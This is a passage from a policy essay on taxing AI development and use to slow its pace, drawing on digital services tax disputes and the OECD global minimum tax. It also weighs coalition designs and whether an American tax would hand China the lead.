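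On 26 June 2026, Trump threatened an immediate 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposed a digital services tax. CBS News' *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax* reports that the tariff would override existing trade agreements. The threat came a day after the EU ratified its trade deal with the United States, according to Stan's *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes* (2026).

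The threatened tariff may be hard to impose. The Supreme Court struck down many of Trump's earlier tariffs in February, and the law he used to replace them allows tariffs for only 150 days, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026). 龙 writes in *签了协议也没用？*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, that the White House planned to use Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 instead. That section requires an investigation first, so the tariff could hardly take effect immediately.

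The five European taxes were still in force in late July. That month, Trump announced an investigation of EU trade practices, which CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* links to fines on technology companies rather than to these taxes. By late November, EU leaders seemed ready for a dispute over a digital tax, according to Raw Story's *'Tide is turning'* (2026), which relies on Politico's reporting. But an EU-wide tax needs the agreement of all 27 members, some of which have much to lose.

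Size probably explains part of the difference between Canada and the EU. Canada sends most of its exports to the United States, while the EU has a larger market of its own and can retaliate. Even a big country puts far more export revenue at risk than it collects from the tax. France collected $875 million in 2025, and it sells the United States goods worth tens of billions of dollars a year. A government that taxed AI heavily enough to slow its deployment would risk the same retaliation, and it would collect less money the more deployment slowed.

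### The global minimum tax

The other precedent is more encouraging about cooperation. In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed that multinational companies with annual revenue above €750 million should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in every country. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, ran the negotiations.

The agreement is designed so that countries gain nothing by staying out. Suppose a company makes $100 million in a country that taxes profits at 5%. It pays $5 million there, and the company's home country can collect the other $10 million needed to bring the rate to 15%. If the home country doesn't, other members can. The low-tax country can't attract companies with its low rate, so it may as well collect the $10 million itself. Ireland, which long attracted American companies with a 12.5% rate, expects €5 billion next year from the higher rate, according to The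 Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026).

More than 60 jurisdictions now apply the global minimum tax. The OECD estimates that it raised an extra €79 billion to €109 billion in 2024, according to *全球最低税首年增收超千亿美元 未影响就业与投资* (2026), an article on the Chinese finance portal 中财网. Researchers compared companies just above and just below the revenue threshold and found no clear loss of jobs or investment.

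That result helps explain why governments could agree to the minimum tax, since each country that joined could expect more revenue without less activity. A pacing tax would aim to reduce activity, so a country that joined an agreement to slow AI would give up some of it in return for safety or time that countries outside the agreement would also enjoy.

The United States also negotiated an exemption from part of the system. Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the rules to American companies, but dropped it in June 2025 after the G7 countries accepted an arrangement for American rules to operate alongside the global ones. Bunn's *Digital Services Taxes State of Play* describes that deal. The wider group of countries adopted the arrangement in January 2026. Other countries can no longer top up the tax on an American group's profits in the United States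 or in a third country. They can still apply a 15% minimum to what the group earns within their own borders, which is why Ireland keeps its revenue.

For AI, this suggests that other countries could impose a token tax on what American companies sell to their residents, but would struggle to tax the compute those companies use for research in California. Most of the companies that would owe a tax on research compute are American, so an agreement without American support would probably have to leave out research, the activity that matters most for catastrophic risk.

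### Ways to make a higher rate hold

Taxing AI where people use it is the most practical remedy. Faivre and Cen point out that governments outside the United States already collect value-added tax on digital services from foreign sellers, who add it at checkout. About 170 countries have a value-added tax, according to Bloomberg Government, though the United States does not.

Business customers are harder to tax. Under value-added tax, a French company that buys software from abroad declares the tax itself and can usually reclaim it, so it has little reason to hide the purchase. A pacing tax would not be refunded, but an American firm would still have one reason to declare the purchase, because it must do so to deduct the expense from its profits. Suppose a profitable firm buys $1 million of tokens abroad and owes a 10% tax. If it declares the purchase and can deduct the tax too, the total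 cost after the 21% federal profits tax is $869,000. If it hides the purchase, it gets no deduction and the cost is $1 million. Hiding becomes cheaper only when the token tax passes about 27%, before counting any penalty. A multinational could legally avoid the tax by having a foreign subsidiary buy the tokens and do the work.

A token tax charged to the customer applies to foreign AI services as well as domestic ones, so it doesn't need a separate border adjustment like the EU's carbon charge. To adjust a tax on chips or electricity at the border, a customs office would have to know how much computing was used to produce each AI answer from abroad. It would face the same problem with other foreign services, since almost any of them can use AI.

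A low token tax is less likely to send work abroad. Suppose an American law firm uses $20 of tokens to write a $1,000 contract, and a foreign competitor uses the same amount but pays no tax. A 10% tax adds $2 to the American firm's costs, which is too little to send the work abroad. A 300% tax adds $60, and some clients would notice. Refunding the tax on exports would protect AI companies' foreign sales, but a government worried about dangerous systems would then slow AI only for its own citizens.

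Irwin and colleagues suggest that a coalition of willing countries could resist American pressure better than one country acting alone, and cite EU laws on privacy and AI that passed despite American opposition. But EU tax laws usually require unanimity, while laws on privacy and AI usually do not. Eleven EU countries agreed in 2013 to work on a joint tax on financial trading, but had not introduced one more than a decade later.

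A coalition of countries whose residents buy AI services can tax AI use, but a tax on research requires the cooperation of the countries that host the computers. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had data on, and China about 15%. The group could therefore be very small, but it would have to include the United States. Governments could instead collect the tax where the chips are made, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. The tax would then be the same for a data centre in Brazil as for one in Virginia. Chips made in China would escape it, which would give Chinese manufacturers an advantage they don't have now.

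A coalition might use the minimum tax as a model for taxing a developer whose home country stays out. If members agreed on a 20% tax on research compute, the full tax on an American developer that spent $10 billion on it would be $2 billion. If members accounted for 40% of the developer's sales, they could charge 40% of the tax, or $800 million, as a condition of selling in their markets. The effective rate would be 8%, and the developer could leave those markets if the rate rose too far. The United States would very likely treat this as an attack on its companies.

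A government could also start with a low rate that rises automatically as other countries adopt the tax. The rate might be 5% at first, 20% once participating countries account for half of the world's spending on AI, and 50% once they account for three-quarters. This keeps the rate low while the tax is easy to avoid, and it gives participating countries a reason to recruit others. But it also gives a country that dislikes the tax a reason to stay out, because joining would raise the rate for every participant, including itself.

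The larger danger is that the rate never rises. Many countries introduced digital services taxes as a temporary measure until they could agree on how to share the right to tax multinationals. The Congressional Research Service (2025) concluded that this agreement probably wouldn't go ahead without American support. In October 2026, countries were still asking the OECD for a plan to continue the work, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*. If countries waited this long to raise a pacing tax, they would miss the period when people most needed more time.

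### Would an American tax hand the lead to China?

Many opponents of an American tax argue that China would overtake the United States while American companies slowed down. The strength of this argument depends on what the tax applies to and how large the American lead is.

According to Epoch AI's 2025 figures, the United States had about five times as much computing power as China. If computing power doubles every year, China would need 2.3 years to reach the current American level. A tax that cut American computing power by 20%, as CCIA expects a full chip tariff to do, would reduce the ratio from five to four and the gap from 2.3 years to two. Measured by computing power alone, the United States would keep most of its lead under a modest tax.

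The lead in capability is much shorter. Open-weight models lag by about three months, and some of the best are Chinese, so the Chinese lag is probably also a matter of months. A tax that delayed American development by four months could use up most of the American lead. This is a serious objection to a high tax on research compute that only the United States imposes. But part of China's progress comes from learning from American models and published methods, so slower American progress would slow China somewhat too.

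The objection about competition between countries is weaker against a tax on use. If Americans pay the same rate on American and Chinese models, the tax gives neither an advantage in the American market, and American companies' sales abroad are untaxed. Developers would lose some income for research. The United States would also adopt AI a little later, but at a rate of 10% the delay would probably be weeks.

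Other American policies, such as letting Nvidia sell advanced chips to China, could affect the American lead more than a modest tax would. A politician who opposes a 10% tax because of China should be at least as worried about those sales. If the United States does lead in computing power by two years or more, it is better placed than any other country to use a few months of that lead to make AI safer.
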